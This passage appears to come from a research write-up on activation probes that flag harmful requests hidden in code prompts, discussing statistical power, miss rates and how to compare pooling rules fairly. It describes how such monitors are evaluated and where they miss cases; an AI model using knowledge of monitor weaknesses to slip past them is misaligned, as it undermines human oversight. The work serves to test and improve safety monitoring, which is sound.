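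The evidence is even weaker if the prompts are not independent. If each harmful request appears in all three positions (before, after and in between the code), the 231 prompts contain only 77 different requests. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 3.03% and 4.76% would require about 2,000 independent prompts per probe, or fewer with a paired test. But the gap between 7 misses and the attention probe's 203 is far too large to be due to chance.

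### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test of pooling rules would give every rule the same training texts, layer and tokens, and repeat the comparison on several training sets. Suppose mean pooling scores 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 on three training sets, each built from a different instruction pair, and attention pooling scores 0.62, 0.77 and 0.92. Changing the instructions shifts the scores by up to 0.30, but attention pooling is 0.02 better on every training set. That advantage would be easy to miss if each rule used different instructions.

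The design should also separate pooling from the steps before it. A researcher could combine each of two ways of scoring tokens (a plain weighted sum and a small network) with each of four pooling rules (the mean, attention, MultiMax and the rolling mean), giving eight probes. Each probe should use the same pooling rule in training and testing, unless the mismatch is under study. Each also needs its own learning rate, penalty and class weights, tuned with the same number of attempts. The researcher should also check the linear mean probe against a standard logistic regression on the same averaged activations.

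Validation data should include the shifts that matter in use, such as a shift to long prompts, but none of the requests or code repositories in the test set. Researchers should report the median run and the spread across runs as well as the selected run. To estimate uncertainty, they should resample both training runs and test texts, keeping all versions of the same request together. They should also test all probes on the same prompts, choose thresholds by the same rule, and fix the main measure in advance.

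Eight designs, each fitted to ten training sets from ten random starts, would require 800 final probes, fewer than half as many as Natarajan and colleagues trained. Long prompts would add the most computation, but a researcher can run them through the model once, store the activations and reuse them for every probe.
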